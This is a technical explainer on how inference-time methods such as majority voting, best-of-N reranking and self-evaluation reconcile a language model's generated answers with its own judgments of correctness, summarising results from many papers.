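# Reconciling what a language model generates with what it judges correct, at inference time

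## Two ways to ask a model for an answer, and how often they disagree

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. A user can ask the model a question, or show it an answer and ask whether that answer is right. The two responses often conflict. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that in September 2023 ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7+8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false.

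Retraining the model is one remedy, but it requires a training run and access to the model's parameters. A less demanding group of methods leaves the model unchanged and works at inference time, while the model is in use. These methods query the model several times, collect its answers or its verdicts on them, and compute a single choice from the results. Understanding them requires knowing what numbers a model provides.

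### How a model comes to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it uses all the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose that after a question about Australia's capital, the token "Can" has probability 0.5, and "berra" has probability 0.8 after "Can". The answer "Canberra" then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

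To produce text, the software around the model picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. It can take the most probable token each time, which gives more or less the same answer on every run. Or it can sample, drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so repeated runs may give different answers. Two common sampling methods exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) used a k of 50 and a share of 0.9 in *The Consensus Game*, the paper that introduced equilibrium ranking.

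Many current models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. A huge number of different texts can then end in "Canberra", too many to add up all their probabilities. Instead, one can estimate the probability of an answer by sampling texts from the model and calculating the fraction that end in that answer.

### One model, two queries

Let x be the question and y a possible answer. The generator is the model when asked to produce an answer. Its score for y is P(y | x, correct), the probability of producing y given the question and a prompt that asks for a correct answer. The label "correct" distinguishes this prompt from one that asks for a wrong answer, which Jacob and colleagues created by changing "Answer:" to "Incorrect Answer:". Their method uses both sets of probabilities.

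The judge is the same model, with the same parameters, prompted with the question x and a proposed answer y and asked whether y is correct. Its score is P(correct | x, y). Papers also call the judge a discriminator, validator or verifier. Computing the score can take as little as one forward pass. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) phrases the query as a yes/no question, adds up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and similar tokens, and compares the total with the same sum for "No". Most of the probability falls on these tokens, so ignoring the rest loses little information. A number obtained from the judge in this way is the model's self-evaluation score for y.

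An invented example will serve from here on. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model gives these scores:

| Answer | Generator's score | Judge's score for "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Canberra | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The generator favours Sydney, the larger and more famous city, while the judge correctly favours Canberra. The generator's column must add up to 1 if these are the only two answers it gives. The judge's column adds up to 1 only by coincidence, because the judge sees each answer in a separate query and could accept both cities or neither. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, deliberately made open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters accept two conflicting answers. They trained the models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then on updated versions with a different answer. The models switched to generating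 the new answer but still accepted the old one as well.

Jacob and colleagues attribute such conflicts to weaknesses in both the generator and the judge. The generator can spread its probability over several contradictory answers, while the judge's probabilities may be badly calibrated or change with the wording of the question. But some of the difference is harmless. As Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, a model can rate "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as equally correct and still generate "heart attack" far more often.

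### What a method can choose from

Reconciliation methods pick an answer from a finite set called the candidate pool. On a multiple-choice test, the pool is the list of options. For an open question, it is usually a set of answers sampled from the model.

Single-sample accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, which is 0.4 in the example. Coverage, or pass@N, is the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. If the samples are independent, coverage in the example is 1 − 0.6^N, or 78% for three samples and 92% for five. Coverage limits the accuracy of any method that only selects among the samples, since such a method cannot return a correct answer that was never sampled.

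Selection can improve accuracy by at most the gap between pass@1 and coverage, which is small on some tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 had a pass@1 of 97.4% on an official 77-question LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. The model made the same few errors in all five samples, so choosing among those samples could not have corrected them.

Agreement is different from accuracy. The generator and judge agree when the judge accepts the generator's answer, or when both rank the same candidate first, whether or not that answer is correct. If the judge had given Sydney 0.9 and Canberra 0.1, it would have agreed with the generator on a wrong answer.

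### Measuring the disagreement

Li and colleagues test whether a model's judgments agree with its own answers, and they randomise which reply counts as consistent. If they simply asked the model whether each of its answers was correct and counted the yeses, a judge that says "correct" to everything would get a perfect score. In one version of the test, a coin flip decides whether the generator's prompt asks for a correct or an incorrect answer. The judge isn't told which, and must reply "True" if the prompt asked for a correct answer and "False" if it asked for an incorrect one. In another version, the judge sees two texts labelled A and B in random order and must pick the one that the generator put forward as the better. A judge that always gives the same reply scores 50%, the same as guessing.

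In June 2023 GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time by this measure, GPT-4 75.8% and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 59.9%. These are averages over very different tasks, and Alpaca's includes a task on harmful questions that the GPT averages leave out. GPT-4 reached 95.3% on trivia questions but only 52.0%, practically chance, when it had to write in line with a given persona and then identify which persona had written the text. All of these figures are also ambiguous, because a pair can count as inconsistent even when the model judges correctly. This happens, for example, when the prompt asks for a wrong sum and the model accidentally produces a right one.

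Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024), in *Truth or Deceit?*, measured something closer to the Sydney and Canberra case. They had LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, two small open models from Meta, rank the options of multiple-choice questions once as generator and once as judge, and counted conflicts between the rankings. The conflict rate ranged from 46.1%, for the 13B model on easy school science questions, to 69.0%, for the 7B model on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. It averaged 59.7% over four benchmarks, and the larger model had fewer conflicts on each of them. Two random rankings of four options would have different top choices 75% of the time, so if a conflict means a different top choice, the 7B model's rankings on MMLU agreed only slightly more often than chance.

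Comparing only top choices can miss disagreement lower down the list, so the *RankAlign* measure covers every candidate, including ones the model would seldom generate. It converts both scores to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and computes the correlation between them. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the correlation was 0.76 on questions about categories ("A poodle is a kind of"). A good part of that correlation comes from both scores separating right answers from wrong ones. The correlation fell to 0.55 among the right answers alone and to 0.45 among the wrong ones. In one case, the same model's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

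### Models of 2025 and 2026

These figures all come from small or old models, and some evidence suggests that the problem has nearly gone away in some newer ones. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then asked in a separate query whether the text was an example. The models' verdicts contradicted what they had generated in 32% of cases for GPT-4o and about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was 2% or less for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer.

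Results from a larger set of tests are less reassuring. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran twelve kinds of generate-then-judge test on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Because chance agreement is higher on some tests than on others, they report (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement. Across the ten models, the score was 0.89 when a model judged a single example of a concept it had generated, and 0.60 when it judged its own list of examples. On a yes/no test, where chance agreement is one half, a score of 0.60 means that the two queries agree 80% of the time.

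In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right option, and then solves its own question. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 with a standard error of 0.16, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The standard errors are large because each model saw few instances of each test, but sampling noise cannot explain all of the spread in scores. Mancoridis and Hitzig also concede that they cannot fully separate consistency from a habit of saying yes. Disagreement in recent models seems to depend heavily on the task, and it can occur even in models with good benchmark results.

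Davidson and colleagues ran a related test on GPT 5.4, using basketball scores. The model was right half the time when asked for the final score of an NBA game from 2013. When shown a score and asked to verify it, the model accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Given one correct and one wrong score for the same game, it would accept only the correct one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), both 10% of the time, neither 18%, and only the wrong one 2%. Because the experimenters supplied the scores to be verified, these results compare the accuracy of the two queries but don't directly measure how the model would judge its own guesses. They also don't establish whether judging is the stronger ability in general.

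The choice of query also matters in applied settings. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, planted contradictions in tax cases, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately. When asked to compute the tax, the four models that were accurate on clean cases gave the answer to the original, uncontradicted case 63–76% of the time. When asked to check the facts instead, the same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. The models were checking the question rather than an answer, so this difference is related to the gap between generator and judge but not the same.

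### Agreeing on a mistake

A model whose generator and judge agree more often is not necessarily a better model. Jacob and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace. If the generator offers "Nairobi" as the correct answer and "Honolulu" as the incorrect one, and the judge labels them the same way, the two agree completely but are both wrong.

Real models come close to this on hard problems. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking open-ended mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected wrong solutions least often when it had written them itself. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's wrong solutions, so part of the reason may be that Gemini's errors are hard for any model to spot.

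There is similar evidence for a looser kind of consistency, which is whether a model gives the same answer to altered versions of a question. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested this in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, using finance questions with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Inconsistent answers had about eight times higher odds of being wrong. But 60% of all wrong answers were highly consistent, and in most of those the model gave the identical wrong answer to every version.

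Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher agreement between generation and judgement reproduced more of a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, at equal performance on medical exam questions. This correlation across ten models disappeared when they compared concepts within a single model, so it is weak evidence that agreement causes mistakes. It is still a good reason to report accuracy and agreement separately.

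The methods for reconciling the two queries fall into a few families:

- Self-consistency voting samples many worked solutions and returns the most frequent final answer, using the generator alone.
- Best-of-N reranking by self-evaluation samples N answers and returns the one that the judge scores highest, either judging each answer alone (pointwise) or two side by side (pairwise).
- Frequency correction adjusts the generator's score for how common an answer's wording is, regardless of whether the answer is correct.
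- Weighted combination merges the generator's score and the judge's score into one number per candidate.
- Equilibrium ranking treats generator and judge as players in a game that rewards agreement, adjusts both step by step without letting them stray far from their original scores, and ranks the candidates by the policies they reach.

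## Voting over many sampled answers

The simplest way to settle on one answer never asks the model to judge anything. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced self-consistency voting for questions where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It works as follows:

1. Sample several worked solutions to the same question, at a temperature above zero.
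2. Extract the final answer from each one, for example the number after "The answer is".
3. Count how often each answer occurs.
4. Return the most frequent answer.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 this changes nothing. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. As T approaches zero, the most probable token gets all the probability, so every sample is the same and voting has no effect. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7.

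### Many routes to one answer

One of their test questions is how far apart two stops are on a 60-mile bike trip, if the first comes after 20 miles and the second comes 15 miles before the end. PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, answered 40 when it took the most probable token at each step, because it subtracted only the first 20 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20.

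If r is a reasoning path and a is the final answer, the total probability of the answer over all routes to it is

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r, a | x).

The fraction of samples that end in a estimates this sum, so the winner of the vote is an estimate of the answer with the highest total. (The probabilities are those after any adjustment for temperature or exclusion of unlikely tokens.)

The answer that wins a vote over many samples can differ from the one in the most probable text. Suppose one text that ends with the answer 40 has probability 0.10, and no other text gives 40. Eight texts that end with 25 have probability 0.05 each, and the remaining 0.50 is spread over many other answers. The most probable text gives 40, but 25 has a total probability of 0.40, so it wins the vote if enough texts are sampled.

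Wang and colleagues compared voting with beam search, which extends several partial texts at once to find a highly probable complete one. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the accuracy of the small model UL2-20B fell from 23.6% to 16.1% when beam search tracked ten texts instead of one. With voting, it rose from 19.7% with one sample to 25.3% with ten. These figures are all close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the comparison is only suggestive.

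Weighting each vote by the probability of its whole text made a larger difference. PaLM-540B scored 59.9% this way on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 74.4% with a plain count. Sampling already makes probable texts appear more often, so weighting them by probability counts probability twice. Correcting the weights for text length brought accuracy back to 74.1%, because the corrected weights were nearly equal.

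### Voting amplifies the favourite

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent sample is correct with probability p. For an odd number of samples n, the chance that the correct answer wins is

Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n samples are correct. This gives:

| Chance that one sample is correct | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
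|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Canberra, with a generator's score of 0.4, is in the bottom row. Eleven samples will include it at least once 99.6% of the time, but the vote will return it only a quarter of the time. Taking more samples makes the vote even less likely to return it. *Odds Law* (2026) identifies this pattern as Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a larger committee is more reliable if each member is right more often than not, and less reliable if each is wrong more often than not.

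Samples can be independent even though they come from the same model. A misconception that affects every sample lowers the probability p that each one is correct on that question, but it doesn't make one sample depend on another.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win the vote without a majority, as long as it is more probable than each wrong answer. If it has probability 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each, it wins in the long run. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if any wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the chance that voting returns the correct answer goes to zero as samples accumulate. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that accuracy on a whole benchmark converges to the share of questions on which the correct answer has the highest total probability, and that the difference shrinks exponentially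 with the number of samples.

The number of samples needed to settle a vote depends on the lead, meaning the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's mathematics model Minerva, estimates that when two answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, both near one half, identifying the more likely one with 95% confidence takes about 4 / (p₁ − p₂)² samples. A lead of 0.2 therefore takes about 100 samples, and a lead of 0.02 about 10,000. Most questions with a clear favourite are settled early, so accuracy levels off, while coverage keeps rising whenever a rare correct answer turns up.

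Accuracy on a benchmark can also rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose a test has two possible answers per question, and the model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. Its accuracy is 62.5% with one sample, 68% with 11 votes and 58% with 101. Accuracy on the easier questions quickly nears 100%, while accuracy on the harder ones slowly falls, so overall accuracy approaches 50% as the number of votes grows. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives the general limit for two-answer questions, which is the share of questions the model gets right more than half the time, plus half the share it gets right exactly half the time. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) covers every possible mixture of difficulties, including some for which accuracy reverses direction infinitely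 often.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting reduces accuracy on real questions. Two small models without a separate reasoning mode, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond 64 times. A 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

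These results are compatible because much of the harm from voting falls on questions that the model would usually have got wrong anyway, where accuracy can't fall far. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points, while one that goes from 40% to nearly 100% gains almost 60.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested four models, none of which they trained further. Each prompt contained a few worked examples, and for each question they drew 40 samples. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results. Their baseline was a single solution written by taking the most probable token at each step. On GSM8K the results were:

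| Model | Single solution | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

Gains were smaller on commonsense questions. PaLM-540B gained 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 6.3 on StrategyQA. When asked to join the last letters of four words, UL2-20B scored zero with and without voting. Usually, 5 or 10 samples gave most of the improvement.

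The gain from voting also depends on the baseline, since one random sample tends to be less accurate than a solution generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) reports that PaLM 2-L scored 82.9% on GSM8K with one random sample, 85.7% with the most probable tokens and 90.4% with a vote over eight samples. Voting therefore added 7.5 points over one random sample but only 4.7 over the most probable tokens.

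### Voting with reasoning models

The models of 2022 made many errors, but the errors were scattered, so correct answers could easily outnumber any one wrong answer in a vote. Models that reason at length make fewer errors, but those errors tend to be more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated this effect with Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing its parameters. Two sizes of the model answered questions from five benchmarks, eight times per question.

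Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question were identical. Turning reasoning on raised that chance in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The effect remained when Althoubi compared only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice, which matters because the reasoning mode is more accurate and so gets a different set of questions wrong.

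Relative to their room for improvement, reasoning models gained at least as much from voting as non-reasoning models did. On MATH-500, eight votes raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for four reasoning models (including Qwen3 in reasoning mode) and 3.5 points for four non-reasoning models. The reasoning models started at 95–96%, so they had less room to improve. Measured as a share of the distance to perfect accuracy, (accuracy with 8 votes − accuracy with 1) / (1 − accuracy with 1), both groups gained a quarter. On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models gained a larger share, 16% against 9%.

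This is because reasoning also reduces the number of questions on which voting is at risk of choosing a wrong answer. Within Qwen3, reasoning cut the average share of questions with fewer than half the samples correct from 37% to 14%. When most samples were correct, voting almost never produced a wrong answer. Althoubi's data therefore show that voting can add few points on easy benchmarks, but they don't show that it has stopped working for reasoning models.

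Results for Gemini 2.5, a family of Google models from 2025, fit this. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Loo considers this too small a gain for 15 times as many tokens, although using fifteen samples instead of one removed four-fifths of the errors. The smaller Flash-Lite model gained 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. That gain is one question if Loo calculated accuracy over all 250 questions used for this model.

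Loo also reports that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 declined beyond 15 samples, and concludes that voting can hurt models that are already reliable. This is weak evidence about voting itself, because the decline was small and Loo had a second model read the solutions and identify the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. The second model could have introduced its own errors.

It is also hard to predict where voting will help. Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, used statistics such as how often samples agree to predict which of 32 small models would gain most from extra samples. The rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.88 when a separately trained model selected the best answer, but 0.00 for voting, with a wide margin of error of 0.46.

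### Answers that are hard to count

Counting requires answers that match exactly. That is easy for numbers, but "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" would split the vote. One remedy is to cluster answers by meaning before counting, for instance by asking a model whether each of two answers implies the other. The largest cluster then wins. Computer programs can instead be clustered by running them on the same inputs and grouping those that produce the same outputs, even if their code differs.

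Chen and colleagues' universal self-consistency puts all the sampled responses into one prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one, so it needs no clustering or counting. This works even for answers such as lists, where responses may share some items without any two matching in full. The method requires one extra query with a long prompt.

Universal self-consistency performed nearly the same as ordinary voting where voting was possible. With eight samples from PaLM 2-L, it got 90.2% on GSM8K, against 90.4% for counting answers. With GPT-3.5 on BIRD-SQL, where models write database queries, it got 45.5%, against 45.6% for clustering queries by output and 42.4% for a single query. Answers can't be counted on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Universal self-consistency raised the share of PaLM 2-L's answers there that an automatic grader rated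 truthful from 62.1% to 67.7%.

However, the model counts votes imperfectly. Going from 8 to 16 samples lowered accuracy on GSM8K, and the model's selections matched the true vote less often. Consistency may also be the wrong criterion for some tasks. When summarising government reports, PaLM 2-L chose summaries closer to the expert-written ones when asked for the most detailed response instead of the most consistent.

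### Stopping a vote early

If the first several samples agree, the rest are probably unnecessary. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues proposed Adaptive-Consistency in *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023). It checks after every sample whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. Let v₁ and v₂ be the vote counts of the top two answers. The rule ignores all other answers and initially treats every split between these two as equally likely. Given the votes, the leader's true share then follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling stops when there is more than a 95% probability that this share exceeds one half.

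After three identical answers this probability is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 93.75%, so sampling continues. A fourth identical answer raises it to 96.9%, and sampling stops. If one answer differs, sampling continues until the count is 6 to 1. At 4 to 4 the probability is 50%, so the method keeps sampling, up to a limit that was 40 answers for most tasks.

Across 17 benchmarks and three models, the rule needed 3.3 times fewer samples on average and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. GPT-3.5 needed 10 samples per question instead of 40, while the weaker Vicuna-13B, whose answers varied more, needed about 22. A newer method, from *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026), alternates between reasoning in prose and writing a program. It treats agreement between the two formats as a strong reason to stop sampling. It also runs the Beta rule in case one answer comes to dominate in only one format.

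A stricter rule guarantees the same winner as the full vote. *EMS* (2026), a method for votes among several AI agents, stops only when the runner-up could not catch up even with every remaining vote. In a 40-vote election, this takes at least 21 votes, far more than the 95% standard requires.

These rules predict which answer will win the vote, which may not be the correct one. In the Australian example, the first four samples are all "Sydney" 13% of the time, and the Beta rule would then stop on the wrong answer. Bahuguna tested a related scheme on GPQA Diamond that stopped after eight samples if at least three-quarters agreed and otherwise took a vote of 64. It used 63% of the full vote's samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama, and its accuracy was within 0.15 points of the full vote's.

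### What voting reconciles

Voting resolves conflicts among the generator's own samples. It returns the answer with the highest estimated P(a | x) without using the judge's score, P(correct | x, a). Universal self-consistency does make a second query, but only to select the response that agrees most with the others, not to judge which is correct.

Any effect of voting on agreement between generator and judge is therefore a by-product, and voting can lower agreement as well as raise it. Suppose the judge accepts any answer that it scores above 0.5, so it accepts Canberra and rejects Sydney. It would accept a single sample from the generator 40% of the time, the winner of an 11-sample vote 25% of the time, and the winner of a 101-sample vote 2% of the time. If the generator's scores for the two cities were reversed, acceptance would rise from 60% for a single sample to 75% with 11 samples and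 98% with 101.

The winning answer's share of the votes provides a measure of confidence without a judge. Wang and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. In Althoubi's tests of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on MATH-500, a randomly chosen correct answer had more agreement among samples than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time with reasoning on and 95% with it off. But agreement can be a poor guide to correctness when weak models answer hard questions. On the GPQA Diamond questions where Llama-3-8B's samples agreed most, its most frequent answer was right only 28.6% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options.

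When all the sampled answers agree, the vote doesn't show whether they are right, so correcting a wrong answer requires another source of information. That source could be the judge, either weighting the votes or replacing the winner. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls a replacement that turns a wrong answer into a right one a "rescue" and the reverse a "regression". Overriding the vote improves accuracy only when rescues outnumber regressions, and the same net gain can come from a few careful changes or from many that mostly cancel out.

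## Having the model score or compare its own answers

To use the judge to choose an answer, one has to turn its verdicts into numbers and then pick a candidate by those numbers.

### From a verdict to a number

The simplest score is the probability of one token. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models whether a proposed answer was true or false and used the probability of "True" as the score, which they called P(True). *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses a tick and a cross as the verdicts, and the score is either the odds, p(✓) / p(✗), or the tick's share of the two probabilities, p(✓) / (p(✓) + p(✗)).

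Odds and shares always rank the candidates in the same order. In the Australian example, Canberra has a share of 0.8 and odds of 4, while Sydney has a share of 0.2 and odds of 0.25. But increasing a share by a tenth, from 0.90 to 0.99, raises the odds from 9 to 99. This difference would matter if the scores were used as vote weights, which a later section covers.

When the score is read from a single token, the model has no chance to check the answer first. It can instead write out its reasoning and then give a verdict. That verdict can change from run to run, so one estimates its probability by averaging over several runs, as with sampled answers. Judging N candidates M times each takes M × N queries, and each may be as long as a worked solution.

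Many recent methods use a grade instead of a yes or no. In *V1* (Singh, Li et al., 2026), the judge reasons about a program and then rates it from 1 (incorrect) to 10 (correct and robust), with 5 as borderline. Whole-number grades are coarse, so ties are common. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li et al., 2026) reports a tie rate of 27% on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands.

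Their remedy is to use the expected grade, Σ_g g × p(g), where p(g) is the probability that the judge gives to grade g. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 55% chance of an 8 and a 45% chance of a 9, and another a 55% chance of an 8 and a 45% chance of a 3. The most probable grade is 8 for both, but the expected grades are 8.45 and 5.75. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the successful attempt scored higher in 73.1% of pairs when this average included 1 grade token, and in 77.5% when it included 20. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised the share from 74.7% to 77.4%. The attempts came from several different agent systems, so these figures describe judging in general and not self-evaluation.

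### Best-of-N reranking

Best-of-N reranking can use any of these scores to pick the highest-scoring of N sampled answers. Unlike a plain vote, it doesn't need answers to match exactly, so it works for essays, proofs and computer programs.

If the judge always scores Canberra 0.8 and Sydney 0.2, this method returns Canberra whenever at least one sample contains it. With eleven samples, at least one almost certainly will, whereas a vote would return Canberra only a quarter of the time.

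However, more samples also mean more chances to draw a wrong answer that the judge likes. Suppose 40% of a model's samples are correct, 50% are wrong in ways that the judge scores below any correct answer, and 10% are wrong in a way that the judge scores above every correct answer. Best-of-N succeeds only if the pool contains a correct answer and none of the deceptive ones, which has probability 0.9^N − 0.5^N:

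| Samples | Coverage | Accuracy of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 60% |
| 8 | 98% | 43% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 19% |

Accuracy peaks at three samples and then falls, even though the pool of samples keeps improving. Agreement between the returned answer and the judge doesn't fall, because best-of-N always returns the answer the judge ranks highest, even when that answer is wrong.

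### Judging answers one at a time

One of several known weaknesses of pointwise scores is that they depend on the prompt, including parts unrelated to the answer. Cheng and Lin's group found that inserting a countdown ("50, 49, 48" and so on to 1) before the verdict helped more than inserting a row of dots. They think the extra tokens let the model do more computation before it gives its verdict. They tested only one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on MATH-500.

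Judges can also be too lenient with the model's own work. Singh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models tend to accept their own wrong solutions, and the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Hard2Verify* pointed the same way. Getting better at solving problems may not cure this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems, then tested them as judges of another model's solutions. Their accuracy as judges changed by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points. (Training them to judge did help; a later section returns to it.)

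If a judge is equally lenient to every candidate, say by adding two points to each score, the ranking stays the same. When every candidate comes from the judge model itself, the ranking is also unaffected by self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Self-preference matters a great deal when different models compete. *AgentLens* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compare the same pairs of coding sessions, with one session from each model. In 18% of the comparisons each judge preferred its own family's agent, while in 5% each preferred the other's. Half of the self-favouring came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with, the most subjective of the criteria.

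When all the candidate answers come from one model, the harm comes from a judge being more lenient toward some of them than others. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes evidence that self-preference is partly a preference for low-perplexity text, meaning text to which the judge model assigns high probability. A judge with this bias would partly repeat the generator's own ranking, so its score would be least useful when the generator's most probable answer is wrong.

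Leniency also does damage through saturation, which happens when good and bad answers both get the top grade, so the grades no longer distinguish them. In one of Singh and colleagues' cases, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 programs for a problem about assigning elements to groups by divisibility, then graded each program alone. Twelve got 10 out of 10, but only four of the 16 were correct, so at least eight of the perfect grades were undeserved. The method returned a brute-force program that passed the examples in the problem statement but took too long on large inputs.

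Finer grades would not have solved every case. On another problem, only one of the 16 programs was correct. Graded individually, it got 8 out of 10, while a wrong program got 10.

### Comparing answers side by side

Showing the judge several answers at once can expose errors it misses when shown only one. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, give an example from a mathematics contest. The task is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy some equations. One solution is 4, 8 and 18, whose product is 576. The other is 1/4, 1/8 and 1/18, whose product is 1/576, the correct answer.

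Of 128 samples from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 67 answered 576 and 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong one. Buvanesh and colleagues picked a wrong solution, which assumed without justification that all three numbers exceed 1, and had the same model grade it 20 times alone and 20 times in random groups of four. The model gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of the runs alone, but only 1 or 2 in 17 of the group runs, where the solution averaged 2.6. In one group run, the model compared the two different final answers to determine which was correct and identified the unjustified assumption.

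The judge can contrast different answers only if the group contains them. About one random group in seven would contain only solutions that answer 576. That might explain the remaining three runs, in which the wrong solution's grades must have averaged at least 6.

V1-Infer, a method from Singh and colleagues, shows the judge a problem and two solutions and asks it to rate both from 1 to 10. The solution with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings count as a tie. Comparing every pair would take a lot of compute, since 16 candidates form 120 pairs, so the method makes a fixed number of comparisons, between one and three per candidate.

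Winning by 9 to 2 is stronger evidence than winning by 6 to 5. V1-Infer therefore gives the comparison between candidates i and j, with ratings r_i and r_j, the weight

w_ij = max(|r_i − r_j| / 9, τ).

Dividing by 9, the largest possible difference, puts the weight between 0 and 1. The floor τ is 0.1. As the ratings are whole numbers, even the narrowest win has a weight of 1/9, or 0.11, so the floor only affects ties. A candidate's score is its weighted win rate,

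μ_i = Σ_j w_ij v_ij / Σ_j w_ij,

where the sums cover its opponents so far, and v_ij is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

The budget goes on two phases:

1. **Coverage.** The method first pairs the candidates at random. It then gives further matches to any candidate that has met fewer than two opponents, choosing the available opponent with the closest score. This prevents one unlucky match from sinking a good answer.
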